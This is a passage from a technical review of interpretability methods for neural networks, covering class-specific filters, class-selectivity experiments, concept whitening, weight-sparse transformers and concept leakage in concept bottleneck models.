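|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| Pascal VOC animals | ResNet-152 | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

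The claim that accuracy didn't suffer is fair for CIFAR-10 and Pascal VOC but not for ImageNet. Accuracy rose by about 23 of 10,000 test photographs on CIFAR-10 and 12 of 1,700 on Pascal VOC, which could easily be chance. On ImageNet it fell by 1.92 percentage points, or about 960 of 50,000 photographs. The Pascal VOC comparison is also uneven, because the team froze more layers in the gated network than in the standard one.

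ImageNet is the only one of the three datasets with more classes than filters. Its gates add up to about 1.6 per filter, or roughly 820 for 1,000 classes, so the average class has the equivalent of less than one fully open filter. That may be why accuracy fell, but one dataset isn't enough to tell.

To measure how specific the filters became, the team calculated the mutual information between each filter's average activation and whether the photograph belonged to a given class. They kept the highest value for each filter and averaged these over all filters. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.112 to 0.160. With ten equally common classes, the highest possible value is about 0.325, so the average filter's activation went from removing about a third of the uncertainty about its best class to removing about half. The filters were still much less specific than the gates, which had settled at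 almost exactly one class per filter.

A deletion experiment gives more direct evidence. The team removed every filter whose gate for planes was above 0.5, and the network could no longer recognise planes. A standard network still recognised planes after the team removed the 10% of its filters that planes activated most. Removing the filters for two classes gave a similar result.

In another experiment, the team fixed the gates by hand, giving each CIFAR-10 class six filters of its own and leaving four for all classes to share. Filters that responded strongly to different classes were then only about half as correlated as in a standard network.

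The gates also helped explain the network's mistakes. For correctly classified photographs, the average pattern of activations was closest to the true class's row of gates. For misclassified photographs, it often also resembled the row of a similar class, such as trucks for cars or planes for ships. Liang and colleagues think the network probably makes these errors because the two classes share filters.

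### Where the filters respond

A filter specific to planes might be responding to the sky behind them. To check where filters respond, Liang and colleagues compared the most active regions of their feature maps with outlines of the animals in Pascal VOC. For cats, the average overlap rose from 0.38 to 0.47 for single filters, and from 0.37 to 0.40 for maps that combined all the filters. They report higher overlap for almost all the animals.

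The filters' overlap with the animal outlines makes it less likely that they depend mainly on the background. But the outlines cover whole animals, so the overlap can't show whether a cat filter responds to the head, the legs or both. The team also scored each single filter only on the animal it located best.

The other application was detecting adversarial examples, the slightly altered images described earlier. The team trained a separate classifier to do this from the activations in the network's layers. It made fewer errors with the class-specific network in all nine combinations of three attacks and three training-set sizes, though the gains were mostly small. With the largest training set, error rates for the three attacks fell from 4.15% to 3.84%, from 4.08% to 3.25% and from 6.46% to 5.87%.

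The class-specific network also seemed much harder to fool. Two attacks that used only the network's output probabilities succeeded 14% and 15% of the time against the standard network, but 2% of the time against the class-specific one. The part-based filter loss, by contrast, left networks slightly easier to fool.

The team only guesses at the cause and didn't test resistance to gradient-based attacks. The baseline is also puzzling, because the paper describes these as the same CIFAR-10 networks as before but gives their accuracy without an attack as 88.03% and 88.85%, about three points below the earlier figures. The attack test may have used a smaller sample of photographs.

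### An index of class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos measured specialisation with an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had adapted from neuroscience. In a convolutional network, a unit here means one filter's entire feature map. The first step is to average the map over all positions, and the next is to average the results over all photographs of each class. The index is

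selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean for the other classes. If a unit's average activation is 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to a single class scores 1.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so activations of 0.009 and 0.003 would also give 0.5. It can also miss information about several classes. Suppose a unit's averages for ten classes are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Its activation carries information about every class, but its selectivity is only 0.33. Both papers acknowledge this limitation.

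### Deleting selective units

If a network relies mainly on its selective units, deleting one should harm performance more than deleting a less selective unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this by setting units to zero one at a time in trained networks and recording how much the test loss rose. They then calculated the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and the rise in loss, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

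The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits, which is almost no relationship. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity in later layers was unrelated to importance. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, there was also no evidence that selective units mattered more.

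Deleting units one at a time can make each look less important than it is. If two units both detect planes, the network may still recognise planes until both are deleted. Overall accuracy can also obscure damage to one class. With ten equally common classes, a network that stopped recognising planes but was otherwise unaffected would lose at most ten percentage points of overall accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues in which deleting selective units lowered accuracy for particular classes, but gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

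The plane experiment doesn't contradict Morcos and colleagues. Liang and colleagues deleted a whole group of filters and looked at the class those filters belonged to, in a network trained so that other filters couldn't easily take over. The standard network in the same experiment still recognised planes, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary networks don't depend on their most selective units.

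### Training for more or less selectivity

Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it removes them from a network that learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training loss to

classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. With α = 1, for example, a rise in average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.45 would offset a 0.10 increase in classification loss. Selectivity is averaged within each convolutional layer and then across all of them, so that the later layers, which have more units, don't dominate.

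They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of their datasets, has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Normal selectivity | When selectivity was reduced | When selectivity was increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22, and was back to normal at 0.12 | Accuracy fell at every setting, to about 25% at α = 5 |
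| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No change down to about 0.09, and a drop of about 2 points near 0.01 | Accuracy was 5 points lower by α = 0.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | Accuracy fell by 0.5 points at 0.07 and by about 1 point at 0.03 | Accuracy fell at every setting, but less abruptly than in ResNet-20 |

The three networks could lose most of their selectivity with little effect on accuracy, and ResNet-18 was more accurate with less of it. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three, even at the smallest α tested.

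Penalizing the selectivity of individual units might only spread it over several units. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 for cats and 1 for dogs, and another has 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. Each has a selectivity of 0.5. But three times the first activation minus the second is 8 for cats and 0 for dogs, so this combination has a selectivity of 1. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Averaged over the network, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had lost selectivity and not just spread it over more units.

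In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest recoverable selectivity hardly changed. The layers still held class information, but more of it was spread over several units. These layers are the closest to the one where Liang and colleagues trained class-specific filters. The experiments therefore show that late layers can work with little selectivity in single units, but not that they can work without any selectivity.

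Leavitt and Morcos looked for other reasons why increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet-20, increasing selectivity caused some units to stop responding to any photograph, which left the network with less capacity. A different activation function kept all the units active, but accuracy still fell. They also considered whether units scored highly on selectivity by responding to only a handful of photographs, but most units in ResNet-20 still responded to more than 80% of the photographs when accuracy had fallen by 5 points.

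### One network, two results

Both teams trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 0.23 points with the gates and fell when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity.

The most obvious difference is which layers the two studies constrained. Liang and colleagues placed gates only after the last convolutional layer, while Leavitt and Morcos applied their selectivity term to all convolutional layers in their main experiments. Early filters detect edges and textures that many classes share, so class-specific filters would plausibly do more harm there.

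Leavitt and Morcos also tried applying their term only to the last three layers. Rewarding selectivity still lowered accuracy immediately in both ResNets. When they discouraged selectivity, the gain in ResNet-18 shrank to less than half a point and ResNet-20 became less accurate. Late layers therefore seem to benefit from the selectivity they normally learn, but not from more. The choice of layers explains at most part of the disagreement, although nobody has tested the selectivity term on the last layer alone.

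It is harder to compare how strongly the two methods changed the filters, because Liang and colleagues don't report the selectivity index and Leavitt and Morcos don't report mutual information. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of units but increased the information they carried about the classes overall. The modest rise in mutual information suggests that the filters changed less than the gates did, although the gates look like a drastic constraint. But a weaker effect can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting.

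A more likely explanation is that the two methods reward different things. In gated training, a filter has to help classify the photographs of its own class, and two thirds of the training passes on CIFAR-10 optimised only accuracy. The selectivity index doesn't depend on whether a unit is useful. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a unit responding only to ten photographs of cats would have a selectivity of 1, though it would miss nearly every cat. A unit can also raise its index by responding less to trucks, even if the network was using it to recognise them. A simple first test would be to calculate the index for Liang and colleagues' filters.

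The gain of 0.23 points is also too small to rule out a slight loss. Liang and colleagues don't report how much their accuracy figures varied between runs, while the other team's results come from 20 runs at each setting. The evidence supports the view that class-specific filters in the last layer reduce accuracy only slightly when there are few classes, but not that they improve it.

### Classes and concepts

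Neither method measures whether a unit represents a single concept. Three hypothetical units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes show how much class selectivity can differ from representing a single concept.

| What the unit detects | Average activation by class | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.8 for cats, dogs, deer and horses, 0 for the rest | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0.9 for planes, 0.45 for birds, 0 for the rest | 0.89 |
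| Cats' heads and cats' legs | 0.8 for cats, 0 for the rest | 1.00 |

The fur detector represents exactly one concept but has the lowest selectivity. The unit with perfect selectivity is entangled, like the cat filter in the opening section. The sky detector looks like a plane detector from its class averages alone.

So the finding that less class selectivity can improve accuracy doesn't mean that readable units are harmful. Training against class selectivity might produce more units like the fur detector, or units that nobody can describe. Leavitt and Morcos didn't examine which. Morcos and colleagues say that they didn't study selectivity for features. They note that Bau and colleagues, who measured concepts directly, found that networks with more concept-selective units performed better on another task, but suggest that those networks may simply have been deeper or had more units in total.

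Class-specific filters are limited in what they can explain. If a filter in the last layer responds only to cats, it works like a partial score for "cat". A reader can see which filters contributed to that answer, but the network's output already gives the class. Readers usually want to know which features of the photograph led to it.

Training for concepts can still increase class selectivity as a side effect. Putting VGG-16's average peak activations into the same formula gives 0.52 without the part-based filter loss and 0.84 with it.

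### Sparse weights in language models

Some recent language models show a similar trade-off between interpretability and performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models to predict Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They searched each model for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

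Making a model sparser without changing its total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for short descriptions of when single weights matter and checked them on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that circuits in weight-sparse models don't match the model's actual computation.

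Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe an earlier activation function, the softmax linear unit, that made more units each respond to a single concept without reducing the language model's performance.

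## Concept whitening: aligning a layer's axes with labelled concepts

A label such as "bedroom" names the scene in a photograph but not the features that make it a bedroom. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) supplements these labels with sets of images that each show one concept, such as a bed, a person or an airplane. Its method, concept whitening, changes one layer of an image network so that each concept has its own axis in the layer's latent space. Users can then check how far along the "bed" axis a new photograph lies.

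Concept whitening replaces a batch normalisation layer, which shifts each unit's activations to a mean of zero and scales them to unit variance. Concept whitening does the same, but also removes the correlations between units and then rotates the axes to align them with the labelled concepts.

### Misleading directions

Many post-hoc methods treat a concept as a direction in an ordinary network's latent space. For example, they collect the activations for images of beds and take the direction from the origin towards them. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why finding almost the same direction for two concepts does not necessarily mean that the network treats them as similar.

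A layer's activations may lie far from the origin. Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (10, 11) for images of airplanes and (11, 10) for images of beds. The vectors from the origin to these two points are only about 5° apart. But if the average over all images is (10.5, 10.5), the two points lie in opposite directions from it.

Batch normalisation corrects this, but it leaves the units correlated. Suppose each unit has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Airplanes average (2, 1) and beds (1, 2), so the arrows are 37° apart. Because the units usually rise and fall together, a large difference between them is much rarer than an equally large sum. Measured in standard deviations, the sum is 1.5 for both concepts, but the difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) is 2.2 for airplanes and −2.2 for beds. When the sum and difference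 are plotted on these scales, the arrows are 111° apart.

Whitening is this kind of rescaling for any number of units. It transforms a list of activations z into

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

where μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair varies together. Afterwards, every unit has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0. In a convolutional network, each position in the feature maps counts as a separate data point.

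Zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. If x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². Two whitened units can therefore still carry information about each other.

### Perpendicular axes for concepts

Whitened data stay whitened after any rotation, so the method can choose whichever rotation suits the concepts best. Let m₁ to mₖ be the average whitened activations for the images of k concepts. The method looks for perpendicular axes q₁ to qₖ, each of length 1, that maximise

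q₁ · m₁ + q₂ · m₂ + … + qₖ · mₖ.

Each term is large if a concept's images lie far along that concept's axis. In a layer with 512 units and seven concepts, the other 505 axes have no assigned concept.

Whitening doesn't make the concept averages perpendicular, as the 111° in the example shows. Suppose two averages of length 1 are 60° apart after whitening. The axes have to be 90° apart, so the angles between the axes and their concept averages add up to at least 30°. If one axis were exactly on its average, the other would be 30° off, and the cosines would add up to 1 + 0.87 = 1.87. Splitting the 30° equally gives the maximum, 2 × cos 15° = 1.93, so each axis ends up 15° from its average.

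With these axes, an average image of the first concept has an activation of 0.97 on its own axis and 0.26 on the other concept's axis. If one concept's average were twice as long as the other's, its axis would miss by about 10° and the other's by about 20°. A concept that the layer represents more strongly thus gets a more accurate axis at the expense of a weaker one.

### Finding the rotation

The rotation problem, as Chen and colleagues write it, is an easy case of a linear problem with quadratic constraints. Such problems are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for using gradient steps, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in networks, also calls the rotation problem NP-hard.

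If the features are fixed, the averages m₁ to mₖ are fixed too. Let M be the matrix whose columns are these averages, and Q the matrix whose columns are the axes. Since the columns of Q always have length 1, maximising the sum above is the same as minimising the squared distance between M and Q. Finding the perpendicular axes closest to a given set of vectors is called an orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors M as USVᵀ, where S contains non-negative numbers called singular values. The best axes are the columns of UVᵀ.

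*The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) proves this for square Q. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008) covers the case with fewer columns than dimensions, which applies when a layer has more units than concepts. The largest possible sum is the sum of the singular values. For two averages 60° apart, these are √1.5 and √0.5, which add up to 1.93, as before.

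The published algorithm already keeps a running average of the concept averages (with the sign reversed), which is the matrix the decomposition needs. Gradient steps may still work better in practice, because a sudden large rotation would disrupt the later layers.

The shortcut doesn't fully apply to the experiments, however. The method needs a single number from each feature map, so Chen and colleagues divide the map into small regions, take the highest value in each and average these maxima. Rotating an axis can change which position has the highest value, so the objective is no longer linear. One could fix the positions, solve the Procrustes problem, find the new maxima and repeat. The objective would never decrease between rounds, but it might not reach its best possible value.

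### Alternating training

Training alternates between two datasets. The network learns to classify photographs for 20 batches while the rotation stays fixed. Training then switches to the concept images and adjusts only the rotation.

The concept images therefore change only the axes along which a reader measures the network's features, and never directly change the features that the network computes. If a layer doesn't distinguish beds from sofas, rotating its axes can't make it do so. The part-based filter loss of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, changes the filters themselves.

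The concept images can come from a separate dataset, so the main training photographs don't need concept labels. But every concept still needs labelled examples. Chen and colleagues took theirs from MS COCO, where annotators had drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object, and cropped each image to its box.

### Accuracy on Places365

Chen and colleagues started from networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 types of place. They replaced one batch normalisation layer with concept whitening and trained for one more pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the network's top-ranked category was correct. The figures for concept whitening are averages over different layers and five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts.

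| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Two networks became slightly less accurate and two became slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the original networks also got an extra pass through the data, so the small gains may come from that extra training.

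Concept whitening reduces accuracy most in the deep layers, where concepts are easiest to recognise, although the loss is small even there. In ResNet18, accuracy was about 54.0% with whitening at most of the early and middle layers, but 53.5% at layer 16, one point below the original network. In ResNet50, it fell from 55.2% at layer 2 to 54.6% at layer 47. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

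All these results apply to networks with a single altered layer, so they don't show how accuracy would change if a designer whitened several layers at once to follow a concept through one network.

### Similarity between concepts

To test whether whitening separates concepts, the team measured the cosine similarity between pairs of images, which is 1 if their activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then divided the average similarity between two concepts by the similarity within them:

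ratio = similarity(p, q) / √(similarity(p, p) × similarity(q, q)).

They also tested an ordinary network with an auxiliary loss that trained some of the layer's units to classify the concepts. The table gives averages for seven concepts in layer 16 of ResNet18.

| Network | Similarity between concepts | Ratio of between to within |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Auxiliary concept loss | about 0.74 | 0.85 |
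| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

In the ordinary network, images of different concepts were almost as similar as images of the same concept. The auxiliary loss barely changed this, so training units to recognise concepts doesn't by itself make the concepts perpendicular.

Whitening made images of the same concept much less alike, as well as images of different concepts. After whitening, the between-concept similarity was 0.05 and the ratio of between-concept to within-concept similarity was 0.35, which implies a within-concept similarity of about 0.14, compared with about 0.79 in the ordinary network. The ratio is therefore higher than the between-concept similarity alone might suggest.

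This test also provides little evidence that the axes align with concepts, although it supports the whitening step. A rotation doesn't change the angle between two lists of activations, so a whitened layer with randomly chosen axes would have about the same ratio.

### The purity test

Chen and colleagues measured how well each axis identified its own concept. Using test images of all 80 objects, they calculated the AUC for ranking images of the chosen object above the others along its axis. They call this AUC the axis's purity. The table shows the results for one set of three concepts in ResNet18.

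| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the axes generally scored higher than the best single filter in an ordinary network and higher than directions from two post-hoc methods. The comparison with the post-hoc methods was somewhat uneven, because their classifiers were trained to distinguish cropped images of one object from photographs of whole places but tested on distinguishing that object from 79 other cropped objects. Concept whitening had fitted its axes to crops of seven different objects at once, which may explain part of its lead. The test also left out the network with the auxiliary loss, which would have been an informative comparison because its units had learned to classify the concepts directly.

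A high score shows that the concept raises the axis's activation, but the axis may also contain other information, and other axes may contain information about the concept. The score also depends on reducing a whole feature map to one number, while the later layers receive the entire map.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on handwritten digits and aligned one axis with the digit 1 and another with the digit 2. In most runs, only one of the two axes scored above 0.8. In a run where both scored above 0.9, a separate network could still recover either concept from any single axis, which is an example of concept leakage.

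### From blue backgrounds to airplanes

In layer 16, the photographs furthest along the "airplane" axis all showed airplanes. In layer 2, the photographs furthest along that axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and those furthest along the "bed" axis had warm colours. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layer approximates a complex concept with simpler features such as colour.

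One photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" when the whitened layer was near the input, and the order reversed when it was deeper. Each depth required a separately trained network, so the rankings come from different networks and don't show how a single network processes the image from layer to layer.

What an early layer appears to have learned also depends on how the researchers reduce a feature map to a number. With their usual method, layer 2 represented "person" as a dark background with vertical streaks of light. When they averaged the whole map instead, it represented "person" as a dense texture. "Bed" changed from warm colours to boundaries between colours when they took only the highest activation. The rotation always finds some direction that fits the concept images, even if the network makes no particular use of it.

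To test whether the network uses an axis, the team shuffled that axis's values among the test images and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the shuffling made no difference to the loss. In layer 16, the "airplane" axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms, and the "book" axis mattered for recognising libraries.

### Skin lesions

The team applied the same methods to classifying 9,058 skin images as malignant or not. They chose patient age below 20 and lesion size of at least 10 millimetres as the concepts because the archive recorded both. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 71.65% for an ordinary ResNet18 and 72.26% with concept whitening. The test set had only about 1,800 images, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

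The age axis was purer than the directions from post-hoc methods, while the size directions were about equally pure across all methods. Shuffling the age axis did not change the loss. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, which fits the fact that doctors also consider size.

The most important axis had no label. When the team looked at the images furthest along it, the axis seemed to respond to lesion borders, and irregular borders are a known warning sign of melanoma. They suggest collecting labelled examples of irregular borders and giving that concept an axis. This is a useful lead for a dermatologist, but interpreting the layer's most important axis still required post-hoc work.

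Chen and colleagues say concept whitening gives insight into what the network is doing but not a full understanding of its computations, because a full explanation would need more constraints and make the network less flexible. For example, a reader can see that a skin image lies far along the size axis, and shuffling can show that size matters on average, but neither explains how the later layers combine size with the other 511 axes to reach a diagnosis.

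### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is easier to interpret than a network with concept whitening, but it is also more restricted, because it has to compute its answer from the concept scores alone. A skin classifier with a bottleneck for age and size would have to diagnose from those two numbers, so it couldn't use a lesion's borders unless someone had included them as a concept.

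Mahinpei and colleagues use an artificial task to show how leaving out a concept can limit accuracy. The correct answer is yes if at least two of three independent features are present, and each feature is present half the time. A network that received the true values of only two features was right 75% of the time. This is the best possible result, because the two features agree in half of all cases, which settles the answer, and in the other half the network can do no better than chance.

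Bottleneck models usually pass on continuous scores rather than yes-or-no values, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* notes that such a layer may carry information beyond the named concepts. Training a bottleneck also normally requires concept labels for the main training images. Concept whitening avoids that requirement and lets the classifier use unnamed features, but a reader can't tell from the named axes alone why the network gave its answer.

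*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the two designs for software agents that learn by trial and error. Some units in each network predict named concepts, while others, called the residual, carry whatever else the task requires. Whitening decorrelates the residual from the concept units, so it is less likely to repeat their information. The method doesn't need to find a rotation, because each concept unit has its own training labels. The researchers often whitened only partially because fuller whitening made training unstable.

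### Concepts that occur together

Whitening requires the axes to be uncorrelated, but many concepts are correlated. Suppose 10% of photographs show an airplane, 50% show sky, and every airplane appears with sky. Perfect yes-or-no detectors for airplanes and sky would have a correlation of 0.33. Two whitened axes have a correlation of zero, so under any rotation, at least one of them must deviate from its concept.

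Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give airplanes and sky as an example. They suggest grouping concepts into broad topics and requiring only that different topics be uncorrelated, so that concepts within a topic can still be correlated. Cropping the concept images to a single object should help the method learn the right direction, but a box around a flying airplane still contains sky. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) notes that such correlations matter when labels apply to whole images, as they did in the skin-lesion study.

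Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that, without a constraint, ordinary post-hoc methods often give correlated concepts nearly the same direction. Their example is beards and neckties, which are correlated in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. A "necktie" direction that partly represents "beard" is misleading for a clean-shaven man in a tie. They propose separating the directions after training, which doesn't require replacing a layer of the network.

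### Variants and applications

Some concepts are related by definition, such as "animal" and "dog". *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds a second condition to the rotation to keep the representation of a general concept close to those of the more specific concepts under it. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) addresses skin lesion images that contain several clinical concepts at once. It uses masks to direct attention to the relevant part of each image when calculating the rotation.

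Other researchers have applied the method to data other than photographs. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) uses it in models that infer people's mental states. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) adds a concept whitening layer to networks that classify a family of crystalline materials.

Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, adapted concept whitening to language models to change the model's answers as well as read its activations. They whiten the activations of the last layer, find the main directions in harmful and harmless answers to the same dangerous requests, and rotate the axes towards them. They note that a singular value decomposition can find this rotation. During generation, their method sets the activations along the harmful axes to zero, then reverses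 the rotation and whitening, without retraining the model.

They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer than to the harmless one. Removing 20 directions from a Llama 3 model without instruction training reduced this from 78% to 45%, compared with 58% for an earlier method that removed the same number without whitening. But it also made harmless answers much less likely, doubling their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) from 5.3 to 10.6. In the instruction-trained Llama, removing 20 directions raised the harmful share from 22% to 25%. In the Gemma models, removing five or more directions pushed perplexity above 150, so the method evidently removed much more than harmful content. Because the directions come from a decomposition, they have no labels, and people have to work out afterwards what each one means.

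In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues criticise the original method for letting the network mix concepts arbitrarily on unlabelled axes. One of them, Rudin, helped design that method. Their version reserves a block of axes for each broad concept. The block for a bird's beak might contain one axis for hooked beaks, one for short beaks and one free axis. If an image has only the label "beak", training strengthens whichever axis in the block already responds most, so people can use images whose exact beak type they don't know.

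In one test, they gave the network labelled examples of black, green, red and white napes (the backs of birds' necks), but included blue napes only under the broad label "nape colour". The free axis picked out birds with a consistent nape colour that none of the labelled axes covered, which the team identifies as blue. The axis for green napes was less successful, since some of its top images showed green leaves behind the bird.

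With 36 detailed bird concepts in ResNet-18, average purity was 0.82 for the new version, 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.67 for ordinary concept whitening. For everyday objects, the two whitening methods were nearly equal in the deeper layers, probably because animals and sports equipment are easier to separate than neighbouring parts of a bird. The bird scores are hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, which gives the new version a purity of only 0.62 on the same 36 concepts when each concept is compared with all the others. The score rises to 0.87 when each concept is compared only with others in the same block, such as different kinds of beak.

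The effect on accuracy depends on which layer is whitened, as it did in the original experiments. In ResNet-18, concept whitening lowered accuracy by less than 2% at most layers and by just under 5% at the worst. When it was applied at the best layer of each of four networks, accuracy on birds rose slightly in two and fell slightly in two, while accuracy on Places365 fell slightly in all four.

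## Tests of what a concept unit contains and whether people can read it

A unit can detect its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Concept leakage occurs when later layers use that information. Suppose a network has to classify photographs of equal numbers of cats and dogs, and one of its units represents fur. Every animal has fur, so the concept's true value is always 1. The unit's score is 0.6 for each cat and 0.9 for each dog, so a later layer can separate the two classes perfectly with a threshold of 0.75. If the scores are rounded, they all become 1, and the layer can do no better than chance, which is 50%.

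With a threshold of 0.5, the fur unit classifies every photograph correctly. Concept whitening's purity score would also fail to detect the problem, as long as everything without fur scored below 0.6. But someone who saw that a high fur score led to the answer "dog" would wrongly conclude that fur distinguishes dogs from cats.

Much of the research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, because they compute their answers from concept scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares several ways of training them. Joint training adjusts all the layers together to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. Sequential training first trains the earlier layers to predict the concepts, then trains the later layers on the predicted scores. Independent training trains the later layers on the true concept labels instead.

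### Concepts that predict too much

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays, using ten concepts that doctors consider relevant. They also trained models with only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a model that received that concept's true value. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the grade.

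| Model | One concept, average of ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so its single unit must have carried much more than the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues considered models trained in the other two ways close to the model given the true concept values. However, the sequential models matched or beat that model for all ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, which suggests that they leaked too.

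The team also marked the pixels in bird photographs that most affected each concept score. The "wing pattern" score depended on the entire bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg. They warn that the methods for marking pixels may not suit this purpose. The finding is still plausible because all training photographs of a species in this dataset have the same concept labels, so a network can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species.

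Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a model sequentially to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as its only concepts, and removed all the fours and fives from the data. Every image then had the same true concept labels, so the labels were useless for the task. The model was still right 69% of the time, even though the layers that computed the concept scores were never trained on the odd or even labels.

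This happens because a concept score also reflects how closely an image resembles examples of the concept. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and later layers can use that difference. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could distinguish odd from even digits 86% of the time.

This works even when the concepts have no meaning. The team drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and used the side an image fell on as a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

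| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy from a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts explain the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the middle column that leakage may persist even with yes-or-no values. By contrast, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat independently trained yes-or-no bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition. The two groups disagree mostly about what counts as leakage, since a hundred yes-or-no values can together reveal a lot about an image even if none reveals more than its own concept's true label would.

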